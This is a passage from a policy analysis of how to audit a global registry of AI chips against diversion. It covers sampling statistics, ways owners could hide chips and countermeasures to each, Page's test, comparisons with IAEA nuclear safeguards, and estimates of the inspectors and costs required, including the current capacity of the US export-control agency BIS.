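The 2,300 random checks that give a 90% chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips are much less effective against smaller diversions. With one round of checks, about 460 missing chips face a 10% chance of detection, and 3,000 face a 50% chance. If the 3,000 stay missing through four independent rounds, the chance rises to

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%.

The same four rounds would have only a 34% chance of detecting the 460.

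All these figures assume that the test never passes a fake. If it missed half the fakes, a cheater could hide twice as many chips at the same risk of being caught.

The checks also don't cover chips that are legitimately absent. When the draw selects a chip listed in the registry as in transit, an inspector might replace it with one easier to reach. A cheater who knew this would list his missing chips as in transit to avoid having them checked.

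With a million moves a year and an average journey of seven days, about 19,200 chips are in transit at any time. If owners claimed that journeys took nine days, the number would rise to 24,700, and the additional 5,500 chips could be anywhere. An owner with two sites could even report the same missing chips as travelling back and forth between them. Similarly, claiming that repairs took 60 days instead of 30 could cover another 3,700 missing chips.

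The IAEA deals with transit by matching each reported shipment with a reported receipt. Every quarter it sends states a list of unmatched foreign transfers, and twice a year it sends a wider statement that includes domestic ones. It leaves out amounts below about 0.002 significant quantities. For a chip registry with a goal quantity of 10,000 chips, the equivalent cutoff would be 20 chips. A registry that records every chip's identifier does not need a cutoff, and a cheater could exploit one by splitting 10,000 chips into about 500 small shipments.

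A sender and receiver who work together can file matching false reports, so inspectors should also select some shipments and wait for them at their destination. If 5,500 of the 24,700 chips in transit are not at their declared location, nine random checks have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Repair shops can confirm their own stock in the same way.

### The routes combined

The next table shows what a cheater could hide by each route. For the two routes with a statistical test, it gives the number of hidden chips that would have a 50% chance of triggering an alarm. For the other two, we assume that nobody checks the owners' claims.

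| Route | Chips hidden | Assumption | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from declared racks | 3,000 | One round of 2,300 checks with a perfect test | Repeated rounds |
| False write-offs | 8,200 | Failure rate known to within 0.05 percentage points | Surrender and inspection of dead chips |
| False journeys | 5,500 | Claimed transit time of nine days instead of seven | Matched receipts, a deadline and checks on arrival |
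| False repairs | 3,700 | Claimed repair time of 60 days instead of 30 | Confirmation by the repair shop |

A cheater who used all four routes would hide 20,400 chips, twice the goal quantity, and have about a 25% chance of escaping both tests.

A more careful cheater who wanted only 10,000 chips could record 9,200 as in transit or under repair and the other 800 as written off. Those 800 would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 7%. An audit that appeared to have a 90% chance of catching a diversion of the goal quantity would almost always miss this one. More presence checks would not help, because none of the diverted chips would be listed in a rack.

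The total is an estimate of how many chips owners could hide, not how many they would steal. It depends heavily on the assumed journey and repair times, which an inspectorate could replace with its own records after a year or two. It also assumes that owners can coordinate, because no single owner has enough repairs to hide 3,700 chips without attracting attention.

### Slow diversion and cumulative tests

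A cheater can also stay below the alarm level in every period and let the diverted chips add up. An owner with 80,000 chips would normally write off 360 a year, or 30 a month, with a monthly standard deviation of about 5.5. If he reports six working chips as dead each month, his average rises to 36, but a monthly alarm with a false-alarm probability of about 5% goes off only at 40 or more write-offs. If 125 such owners, who together hold all 10 million chips, did the same, they would divert 9,000 chips a year.

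The simplest defence is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds each month's excess to a running total. Random ups and downs partly cancel, while a steady theft keeps adding to the total. But with a plain sum, earlier good luck can hide later theft. If an owner happened to have two fewer failures a month than expected for two years, his total would stand at −48, and he could then take six chips a month for eight months before it returned to zero.

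Page's test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, removes this credit. Each month, the inspectorate takes the number of write-offs and subtracts the expected number plus a small allowance. It adds the result to the running score, but resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative:

new score = max(0, old score + write-offs − expected number − allowance).

A common choice for the allowance is half the monthly theft that the inspectorate wants to detect. Here the allowance is three chips, and the alarm goes off when the score exceeds 20. In the example below, the owner adds six false write-offs a month, starting in month 4.

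| Month | Write-offs reported | Plain sum of excess over 30 | Page's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 37 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 34 | 11 | 5 |
| 6 | 38 | 19 | 10 |
| 7 | 33 | 22 | 10 |
| 8 | 39 | 31 | 16 |
| 9 | 36 | 37 | 19 |
| 10 | 38 | 45 | 24 (alarm) |

No single month reaches 40, but the score passes 20 in the seventh month of the theft, after 42 chips have been stolen. Seven months is about the average delay for a theft of this size. An honest owner would trigger the alarm roughly once in twenty years, so with 125 owners the inspectorate would have about six false alarms a year. The simple monthly test would give each honest owner a false alarm about every two years.

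Like the annual test, Page's test depends on an accurate baseline. If the true failure rate were 0.50% instead of 0.45%, an honest owner would trigger the alarm about every 18 months. If it were 0.40%, the cheater in the example could continue for about two years on average before an alarm. Using each owner's own history as the baseline would reduce this problem, but a theft that began on the first day would become part of the baseline.

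The IAEA's statistical manual (1982) covered the analysis of successive MUFs in its final chapter, on current developments. Later experience suggests that nuclear operators had trouble acting on such series. At the Tokai reprocessing plant in Japan, the difference between the plutonium shipped in and the amount measured there accumulated from 1977 and had reached 206 kg when Japan disclosed it in January 2003. Japan later attributed all but 59 kg to waste, fuel cladding and radioactive decay. Lyman questioned how anyone could derive such precise figures from material so hard to measure.

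Officials had said in 2001 that near-real-time accounting was fully operational at THORP, the British plant with the broken pipe. Yet the leak continued for about eight months before the accounts department noticed a growing discrepancy. A monthly test is only useful if someone runs it every month and has the authority to act on the result.

### Taking in the dead chips

False write-offs are the largest gap in the table, and better estimates of the failure rate would close it slowly at best. In nuclear accounting, an operator can adjust the material unaccounted for (MUF) to any value he likes through entries such as discards, transfers to waste and corrections to earlier declarations, if nobody verifies them. The IAEA calls these entries "MUF tuners", and a chip write-off that rests only on the owner's word works the same way.

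The remedy is to require owners to surrender failed chips. When a chip fails, its entry stays in the active registry, marked as awaiting surrender. The owner sends the chip to a depot run by the inspectorate or the maker within, say, 30 days. The entry leaves the active registry only after depot staff read the chip's markings, photograph it and confirm that nobody has surrendered the same identifier before. For the invented registry, depots would receive about 120 chips a day worldwide.

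When owners surrender the chips they write off, the failure rate matters much less, because the inspectorate no longer has to guess how many write-offs are plausible. It mainly has to check that the surrendered chips are the ones that were written off. To catch relabelled scrap, staff can thoroughly examine a random sample once the owner has handed over the chips and can no longer swap them.

The sample of about 100 write-offs from the previous section has a 90% chance of detecting 1,000 false ones, far fewer than the alarm test's limit of 14,600. Examining 500 write-offs lowers the sample's limit from 1,000 to about 200. Even if the examination exposes only half of the substitutes, both samples can detect diversions far below the goal quantity.

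Staff could begin the examination by trying to switch the chip on. A chip with faulty memory may still start well enough to sign a random number, which would confirm its identity. If the chip is completely dead, staff could open the package and compare the silicon with the maker's records. This destroys the chip, but it is already unusable.

Some owners will object that they shred old hardware to protect customers' data. This is a stronger reason to shred disk drives than AI chips, because a chip's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. An owner who still wanted to shred a chip could do so at the depot in front of staff.

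The depot can't receive chips that burned in a fire, fell off a ship or disappeared in a burglary. These should stay in the registry as unaccounted for, even when the owner has a police report. If they make up 2% of write-offs, they add 900 chips a year, or 4,500 after five years, which is almost half the goal quantity. The inspectorate should count that total against the goal quantity and look for owners who report such losses too often.

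### From a discrepancy to a report

According to the ESARDA course book, an audit can document an anomaly but can't by itself explain the cause, which may be a clerk's mistake or a deliberate falsification. The inspectorate therefore needs a fixed procedure with deadlines for investigating when an inspector can't find a chip. One version could take 15 days.

1. **Day 0: freeze the records.** Inspectors copy the registry entries, movement logs and repair records for the site, so that nobody can backdate an entry to explain the gap. Chips stay in the building unless an inspector records their departure.
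2. **Days 1–3: hear the explanation.** The owner has three days to find the chip or provide a record from someone else, such as a carrier or repair shop. Inspectors contact that party directly.
3. **Days 4–7: enlarge the sample.** If the chip is still missing, inspectors draw more chips at the same site. At a site with 10,000, another 228 checks have a 90% chance of finding a further gap if 100 more chips are missing.
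4. **Days 8–14: count the site.** If the larger sample produces another unexplained gap, inspectors check all 1,250 servers and compare every identifier with the registry.
5. **Day 15: report.** The inspectorate tells the responsible government or council which chips are missing, what the owner said and what remains unexplained.

If the larger sample is clean, inspectors can skip the full count and report the single missing chip as unresolved. They should go straight to the full count when the first evidence is serious, such as a warehouse full of replicas.

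Most of these steps have a nuclear counterpart. The IAEA uses a follow-up sampling plan when inspectors find a defective item, and it may conclude that material is missing if the operator can't explain a discrepancy. States must send a special report if they lose more than a specified amount. Refusing inspectors access to a place they have a right to enter is itself treated as a possible anomaly. The same rule makes sense for chips, because otherwise an owner with something to hide would do best to refuse access and accept a complaint about poor cooperation.

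But the agency's timetable would be too slow for chips. It usually reports an inspection's results to the state within 60 days, including any unresolved discrepancies. It usually reports its conclusions on the material balance within 60 days of the end of the month in which it verified the stock. In 60 days, 10,000 H100s at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier could complete two training runs of 10^25 FLOP.

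### False accusations and delay

If auditors treated every discrepancy as proof of cheating, they would accuse someone in nearly every round. With the late entries and typing mistakes assumed in the previous section, about 18,200 entries in the invented registry would be wrong for innocent reasons. A sample of 2,300 would include four of them on average, and only about 1.5% of samples would include none. A diversion of 10,000 chips would add two or three more discrepancies to the sample, so the number of discrepancies is a poor guide to whether anyone cheated.

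Statistical alarms need the same caution. Suppose the inspectorate tests each of the 1,000 sites separately every year, and ten owners have each stolen enough chips from one site to face a 90% chance of detection at a 5% false-alarm probability. The tests would flag nine guilty sites and about 50 innocent ones, so only 15% of the alarms would be real. Lowering the false-alarm probability to 1% would cut the number of innocent sites flagged to about ten, but the tests would catch only about seven of the ten thieves. About 42% of the alarms would then be real.

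Lyman thinks nuclear inspectors should accept more false alarms. Travellers put up with them at airports because they understand how much harm a missed attack could do, and he sees no reason to be more lenient with plutonium. The comparison omits the time and money it can take to resolve an alarm. Airport staff can search a bag in minutes, whereas the operator of the plutonium fuel plant in Tokai spent $100 million removing and cleaning old glove boxes and installing new ones.

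Most innocent gaps in a chip audit should be easy to resolve, because the inspector has a particular identifier to look for and can usually find the chip with a phone call or a walk to another hall. This favours a much lower threshold for asking questions than for accusing anyone. The inspectorate could investigate whenever the number of sampled chips it can't find is above a level that an honest site would exceed 5% of the time, but allege a diversion only after a full count or with documents from a third party.

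Discrepancies in nuclear inspections have also gone unresolved for years when inspectors had no deadline. At the Tokai fuel plant, the IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the glove boxes, but the operator refused. The operator agreed to shut down the plant and recover the powder only after the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the dispute public in 1994. At Cadarache in France, the European Union's nuclear inspectors reported an unacceptable amount of missing plutonium in 2002 and did not accept the operator's explanation until 2004. Lyman attributes cases that lasted years or even decades to the IAEA's reluctance to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations.

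The official explanations in these cases were powder stuck in equipment and poor records of old material. An early accusation of theft would have been wrong both times. But for years nobody could rule out theft, and a state that had taken plutonium could have offered the same explanations.

An inspectorate can reduce this conflict by reporting facts on a fixed date, even if it can't yet assign blame. On day 15 it can state that 40 chips are missing without explanation in the owner's records, which is true whether he is a thief or careless. A government could then suspend his purchases of new chips until he accounts for the missing ones. An honest owner would lose some time but could get the suspension lifted by finding the chips, while a dishonest one would have to produce hardware he no longer has and could not legally buy replacements during the suspension.

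## Estimating the inspectors, visits and money required

Four rounds of 2,300 checks in the invented registry come to 9,200 checks a year. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, which suggests a staff of nine or ten. But each random sample reaches about 900 of the 1,000 sites, so the inspectors also have to make 3,600 visits a year. With 200 working days each, ten people would have to make almost two visits a day and never spend a day travelling. (This and later figures for the registry are illustrative.)

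### A staffing formula

Some of the work depends on the number of visits and some on the number of chips. The number of inspectors is

[V × (k × (a + b) + r) + k × n × c + F] / W.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Visits a year | 3,600 |
| n | Chips checked a year | 9,200 |
| k | Inspectors in a team | 2 |
| a | Travel per visit | 1.5 days |
| b | Entry and walk through the halls | 0.5 days |
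| c | Time to test one chip | 1 hour, or 1/8 of a day |
| r | Preparation and report per visit | 1 person-day |
| F | Follow-up of discrepancies | 160 person-days |
| W | Working days per inspector a year | 200 |

A team of two lets one inspector test chips while the other keeps records and watches the exits. The hour per chip includes attestation, opening the server and taking photographs. For follow-up, the error rates assumed earlier give about four innocent discrepancies per round, or 16 a year, and each takes ten person-days to resolve. The formula then gives

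[3,600 × (2 × 2 + 1) + 2 × 9,200/8 + 160] / 200 ≈ 102 inspectors.

Each inspector would check about 90 chips a year. Visits take up 88% of the work, so halving the time per chip would save only about six inspectors, while halving the travel time would save 27.

If an inspector costs $200,000 a year, including office and support staff, and each trip costs $1,500 per person, the audit costs about $31 million a year. That is 0.01% of what the 10 million chips would cost at the 2025 price used earlier.

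The next table shows how the estimate changes with site size and the goal quantity. Every case assumes a registry of 10 million chips and four inspection rounds a year, each with a 90% detection probability.

| Sites | Goal quantity | Checks a year | Visits a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sites of 100,000 chips | 10,000 | 9,200 | 400 | 22 |
| 1,000 sites of 10,000 chips | 10,000 | 9,200 | 3,600 | 102 |
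| 10,000 sites of 1,000 chips | 10,000 | 9,200 | 8,220 | 218 |
| 100 sites of 100,000 chips | 1,000 | 92,000 | 400 | 133 |
| 1,000 sites of 10,000 chips | 1,000 | 92,000 | 4,000 | 223 |
| 10,000 sites of 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 92,000 | 36,000 | 1,023 |

With 1,000 sites, lowering the goal quantity to 1,000 chips takes ten times as many checks but only about twice as many inspectors, because inspectors were already visiting nearly every site. With 100 large sites, it takes six times as many inspectors. A registry with many small sites is expensive to audit at either goal quantity, which is a reason to let owners keep small stocks only if the chips can be checked remotely or the owners can send in selected chips.

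Inspectors could also visit several nearby sites on one trip. If this cut travel to half a day per visit, 66 inspectors would be enough for the standard case. But once a team has appeared at one data centre, other owners in the same city may guess they are next, so teams would need to move quickly or start at several sites at once.

### The IAEA as a benchmark

The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in states with safeguards agreements. The annual number has changed little since 2017. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* gives 2,843 for 2017 and 3,011 for 2018, and Baker cites 2,900 for both 2019 and 2020. But the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 24% between 2010 and 2018.

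Part of the explanation may be that the IAEA inspects less often where it has other reasons for confidence. Baker describes "integrated safeguards", under which the agency relaxes its goals for timeliness and detection probability at declared sites once it concludes that a state has no undeclared ones. A chip inspectorate could copy this only if it had equally good evidence that a state had no undeclared data centres.

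The IAEA's head of safeguards told Nuclear Engineering International that the agency's inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023. That is about 4.7 days per activity. The 102 chip inspectors would spend about 16,700 days on visits and travel, or 4.6 per visit. The assumptions about each trip therefore look reasonable if the IAEA's days include travel.

The assumption about the working year looks much less realistic. Shavit reports that the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021, so 14,000 days comes to 50 days per inspector, while the formula assumes that each chip inspector spends 163 days in the field or travelling. Nuclear inspectors spend the rest of the year on other work, such as reviewing declarations and preparing reports, and chip inspections would require some of that work too. If chip inspectors could manage only 50 days each, the same 3,600 visits would take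 about 334 inspectors and cost about $78 million a year. The estimate of 102 inspectors is therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

### Shavit's 232 inspectors

Shavit's audit of training runs would need about 232,000 chip checks a year worldwide. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, and he concludes that a bureaucracy about the size of the IAEA could do it.

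An inspector who checks a thousand chips a year checks five per working day, spending about 96 minutes on each. That seems manageable at a central depot, and Shavit says the rate is especially plausible if owners bring their chips to one. He points out that AI chips usually sit in servers that are easy to remove, and that an owner could take out the storage drives first to protect sensitive data. Some owners might prefer sending their chips to a depot to having inspectors in the building. But couriers would have to move more than 600 chips a day, along with the servers around them.

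If inspectors travelled to the chips instead, the audit would need many more staff. Suppose the 10 million chips in Shavit's scenario were spread over 1,000 sites. Each 30-day round would require about 19 checks at every site, so inspectors would have to visit every site each round, making about 12,200 visits a year. The staffing formula then gives about 610 inspectors. Shavit's estimate is therefore good for an audit by post, but too low by a factor of two or three for an audit by visits.

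### Baker's comparison with nuclear inspections

Baker compares the cost of inspecting AI chips with that of nuclear safeguards in three ways, and counts anything less than ten times the nuclear figure as roughly similar.

He compares the IAEA's 2,900 inspections a year with estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, only some of which had advanced AI chips. Visiting each site once or twice a year would therefore take well under the IAEA's total. Quarterly rounds in the invented registry take 3,600 visits, which is more than the IAEA's total, but by much less than a factor of ten.

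Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year, assuming that inspectors visit 80% of 700 facilities and examine 250 items at each. It also checks 25,000 seals. The 9,200 chip checks are a small fraction of the combined total, and Shavit's 232,000 are 1.4 times that total. However, reading a seal probably takes less time than opening a server and testing a chip, so the comparison understates the work of inspecting chips.

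Baker's third measure is lost output. He assumes that inspections cost the average nuclear plant two days of production a year. Nuclear electricity makes up 0.4% of gross world product, so the loss is about 0.002% of world output. For AI, he assumes that each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day. If a violation takes 10,000 chips, inspectors have to check 0.023% of the stock for a 90% detection probability, and the loss is

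0.023% × 100/365 ≈ 0.006%

of what the chips produce. Baker deliberately overstates the cost by treating AI chips as the source of all world output, and still gets only three times the nuclear figure. Four rounds a year would raise the loss to 0.025%. But if AI chips accounted for 5% of world output, the loss would be about 0.001%, less than for nuclear plants.

Owners would probably lose the use of fewer than 100 chips per check. If each check stopped only one server of eight chips for a day, 9,200 checks would take up 73,600 chip-days. A chip bought for $31,000 and used for five years costs about $17 a day, so the total would be about $1.3 million a year. With Baker's figure of 100 chips per check, it would be $16 million, half the inspectorate's own budget. The cost to owners therefore depends on whether an inspector can test one server without interrupting a job that runs on many others.

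### Which assumptions from 2023 have aged

Shavit's scenario of 10 million chips was meant to describe the world after several more years of growth. It was more than five times the stock in 2022, and he assumed that each chip would be three times as fast as an H100, for a total of 30 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, almost three-quarters of that capacity. Auditing the 2025 stock by Shavit's method would take about 170,000 checks and 170 inspectors.

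A report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2023), cited a prediction that the AI chip market would grow by about 30% a year. If the stock had grown at that rate from 2 million chips in 2022, it would have reached only 4.4 million by the end of 2025. 22 million H100-equivalents would be about 15.5 million chips if the world's chips had the same mix of models as the smuggled ones in Epoch AI's estimate. An inspectorate that had hired staff based on the 30% forecast would now be far too small.

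Baker's range of 100 to 1,000 large data centres is probably out of date too, since one analyst he cites thought the number had doubled in five years. There seems to be no complete public count of AI data centres, but the stock of chips allows a rough estimate. At 10,000 H100-equivalents per site, 22 million would fill 2,200 sites. To detect the loss of 10,000 H100-equivalents with 90% probability, inspectors would have to make about 5,065 checks a quarter. They would visit about 1,980 sites each quarter, which comes to about 7,900 visits a year. The formula gives 225 inspectors and a cost of about $69 million (illustrative arithmetic).

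That is 2.6 times the IAEA's annual number of field activities, which is within Baker's limit of ten times. But Baker expected the number of inspections to stay roughly similar to the IAEA's, and that would require less frequent visits or chips kept in fewer, larger sites.

### What the US government can do now

BIS, the US export-control agency, is far short of this capacity. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald says BIS does about 1,500 end-use checks a year and thinks very few are routine checks on AI chips. Schneider and colleagues recommended 5,000 inspections a year, more than three times BIS's total for all controlled goods.

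BIS checks goods abroad through export control officers. According to the law and national security publication Lawfare, a single officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. If a tenth of the invented registry's sites were in that region, checking them would require about ten inspectors working full time on chips alone.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. From fiscal year 2020 through 2024, BIS selected 642 shipments out of more than 9.3 million, or about one in 14,600. The number selected each year rose from 84 in 2020 to 238 in 2023, then fell to 174 in 2024.

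Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in the agency's records at the time of the audit. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but staff had not closed the files on time, and half of these had been open for more than a year. BIS rules give staff ten days to submit a favourable result and five days for an unfavourable or incomplete one. The agency's computer system can't send reminders about overdue checks, so supervisors have to look through the records one at a time. Managers learned of the backlog only from the audit. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, which call for regular monitoring of every check until it is closed.

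A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), covers goods at risk of reaching Russia and Belarus. It describes five steps in each check: a specialist chooses the shipment, staff arrange the visit, an officer inspects the goods, the specialist documents the result and someone follows up if necessary. Staff notify the foreign government or the company before the visit, so a chip inspection done this way would not be a surprise.

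Officers could not reach a verdict in 94 of 676 such checks (14%) in 2022 and 2023, for example because the company refused to cooperate or they couldn't find it. If inspectors had to repeat the same share of the 3,600 visits in the invented registry, the inspectorate would need 12 or 13 more people. Investigations generally take four to five years, so BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus that it opened during the period under audit. The 160 person-days of follow-up in the staffing formula are for tracing innocent discrepancies and would not cover even a few serious cases.

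The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald say this would not fully close the agency's resource gap. The $31 million audit would use about 7% of that request, so money may be less of an obstacle than recruiting 100 inspectors, getting permission to work in other countries and making sure someone reads the reports.

### Private auditors and who pays them

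Grunewald proposes that BIS leave most of the visits to private companies. Importers of certain goods would have to hire an auditor accredited by BIS, either as a licence condition or in return for an exemption from licensing. Large accounting firms, manufacturers, new firms and inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas could apply for accreditation. Auditors would have to submit their plans to BIS for approval and report any evidence of a violation. They could replace visits with cheaper methods if they found good ones.

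The proposal estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. Each inspection would cost about $3,000, compared with $8,700 per visit in the staffing example. Using auditors who live near the data centres and work alone could account for much of the difference.

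The 95% figure makes more sense as the chance of visiting the right site than as the chance of finding a missing chip. Auditors would count the servers and examine only a few closely, so they could easily miss one chip taken from a server that is still in its rack. If sites received an average of three random visits in six months, each would have about a 95% chance of at least one, so 420 visits would cover about 140 sites with some 7,000 chips each. For the 10 million chips in the invented registry, the proposed rate means 8,400 visits and $25 million a year. These visits would be very good at finding emptied sites, but the chance of detecting a few missing chips at every site would depend on how many chips the auditors tested.

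An importer will prefer an auditor who finds nothing, so an auditor known to be strict could lose customers even if nobody ever offers a bribe. The Super Micro indictment's allegation of a "friendly" auditor suggests that smugglers have already thought of choosing a lenient one.

Grunewald's proposal partly addresses this, because BIS would accredit the auditors and could penalise any who failed to carry out an approved plan. That would deter auditors from skipping visits, but not necessarily from deliberately overlooking problems during them. BIS could reduce the temptation further by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a fee on each registered chip, so that owners could neither choose nor dismiss them. This would weaken the price competition that the proposal relies on, though auditors could still compete for accreditation.

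BIS should also repeat some audits itself without telling the auditor which ones. If an auditor had wrongly cleared one site in ten, 22 random repeat visits would have a 90% chance of including at least one of those sites. Repeating 5% of 8,400 visits would mean 420 a year, more than a quarter of all the end-use checks BIS makes now. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need three full-time staff for two to five months to set up the programme, then 6 to 14 staff to run it. Those numbers seem too low to include many repeat visits abroad.

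### The price of each method

The next table compares visits with three ways to check chips remotely. The cost of delay checks comes from a published estimate, and the other costs are based on assumptions.

| Method | Cost a year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| On-site visits | $31 million | 9,200 chips on 3,600 visits |
| Return requests | $9 million | 9,200 chips at $1,000 each |
| Video walkthroughs | $4 million | 3,600 sessions at one staff day each |
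| Delay checks | $2.5–12.5 million | Landmark servers for all running chips |

The $1,000 for a returned chip would cover couriers in both directions, a technician to remove and refit it, and an hour or two of testing. It leaves out the secure storage rooms and trained staff that embassies would need. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting these at first to a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. If cheaters could retrieve half of the requested chips in time, the cost would double to $18 million.

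Video is cheap because nobody travels, but it can't rule out replicas. Fixed cameras would cost extra. Avellar and Grunewald would prefer the tamper-proof models that the IAEA has, but these are not commercially available.

The estimate for delay checks comes from earlier work on location verification that Avellar and Grunewald cite. It covers only the network of landmark servers. Developing the firmware would add less than $1 million. Spread over 10 million chips, the servers would cost between $0.25 and $1.25 per chip a year. Avellar and Grunewald expect chipmakers to set up the network, so the inspectorate might not have to pay for it. But someone would have to protect the servers, because an attacker who controlled one could falsify its measurements.

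### A plan with remote checks and test visits

Avellar and Grunewald recommend continuous delay checks as the first line of detection, video for periodic confirmation, and visits for high-risk exports or anomalies. Visiting only suspicious sites would miss a cheater who could deceive the remote system, so some visits should go to random sites that have passed every remote check.

Suppose that 9.5 million chips in the invented registry can answer delay checks, while the other 500,000 are spares in storage or older models without the software. The plan could have four parts:

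- Landmark servers check the 9.5 million chips every day.
- Owners return about 230 of the other chips each quarter. This gives a 90% chance of detecting 10,000 missing ones, even if a cheater can fetch half of the requested chips in time.
- Inspectors visit 100 random sites each quarter and test 23 chips at each, including chips that have just passed a delay check.
- Inspectors make another 100 visits a year in response to remote alarms.

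This takes 500 visits and 28 inspectors. The total cost is between $10.5 million and $20.5 million a year, depending mainly on the landmark servers.

The saving comes at the expense of protection against an expert cheater. If he empties one site and relays its signals well enough to deceive the landmark servers, the random visits have only a 34% chance of reaching that site within a year. If the remote system has an 80% chance of exposing him, the combined chance is

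1 − (0.2 × 0.66) ≈ 87%.

The result therefore depends heavily on how well the remote system works, and random visits would be slow to show this. Even if inspectors made 400 visits and found nothing wrong, seven sites registered as holding 70,000 chips in total could be empty, because the chance of missing all seven would be about 5%. The inspectorate would find weaknesses sooner by running trials in which it moves chips with an owner's help and tries to deceive its own landmark servers.

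Until such trials have gone well, the inspectorate could randomly sample 2,300 chips a year from the whole registry, in four rounds, instead of visiting 100 sites a quarter.

| Plan | Visits a year | Inspectors | Cost a year | Chance of finding an emptied site within a year if remote checks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits only | 3,600 | 102 | $31 million | Over 99.9% |
| Remote checks, 100 random sites a quarter | 500 | 28 | $10.5–20.5 million | 34% |
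| Remote checks, 2,300 random chips a year | 1,850 | 52 | $19.5–29.5 million | 90% |

The last plan costs almost as much as visits alone if the landmark servers are expensive, but it can expose a careless smuggler within days instead of months. It seems the better choice for the first few years, and for longer if the likely cheater is a government. An agency mainly concerned with commercial smugglers could switch to the cheaper plan once its own experts had repeatedly failed to deceive the remote system.
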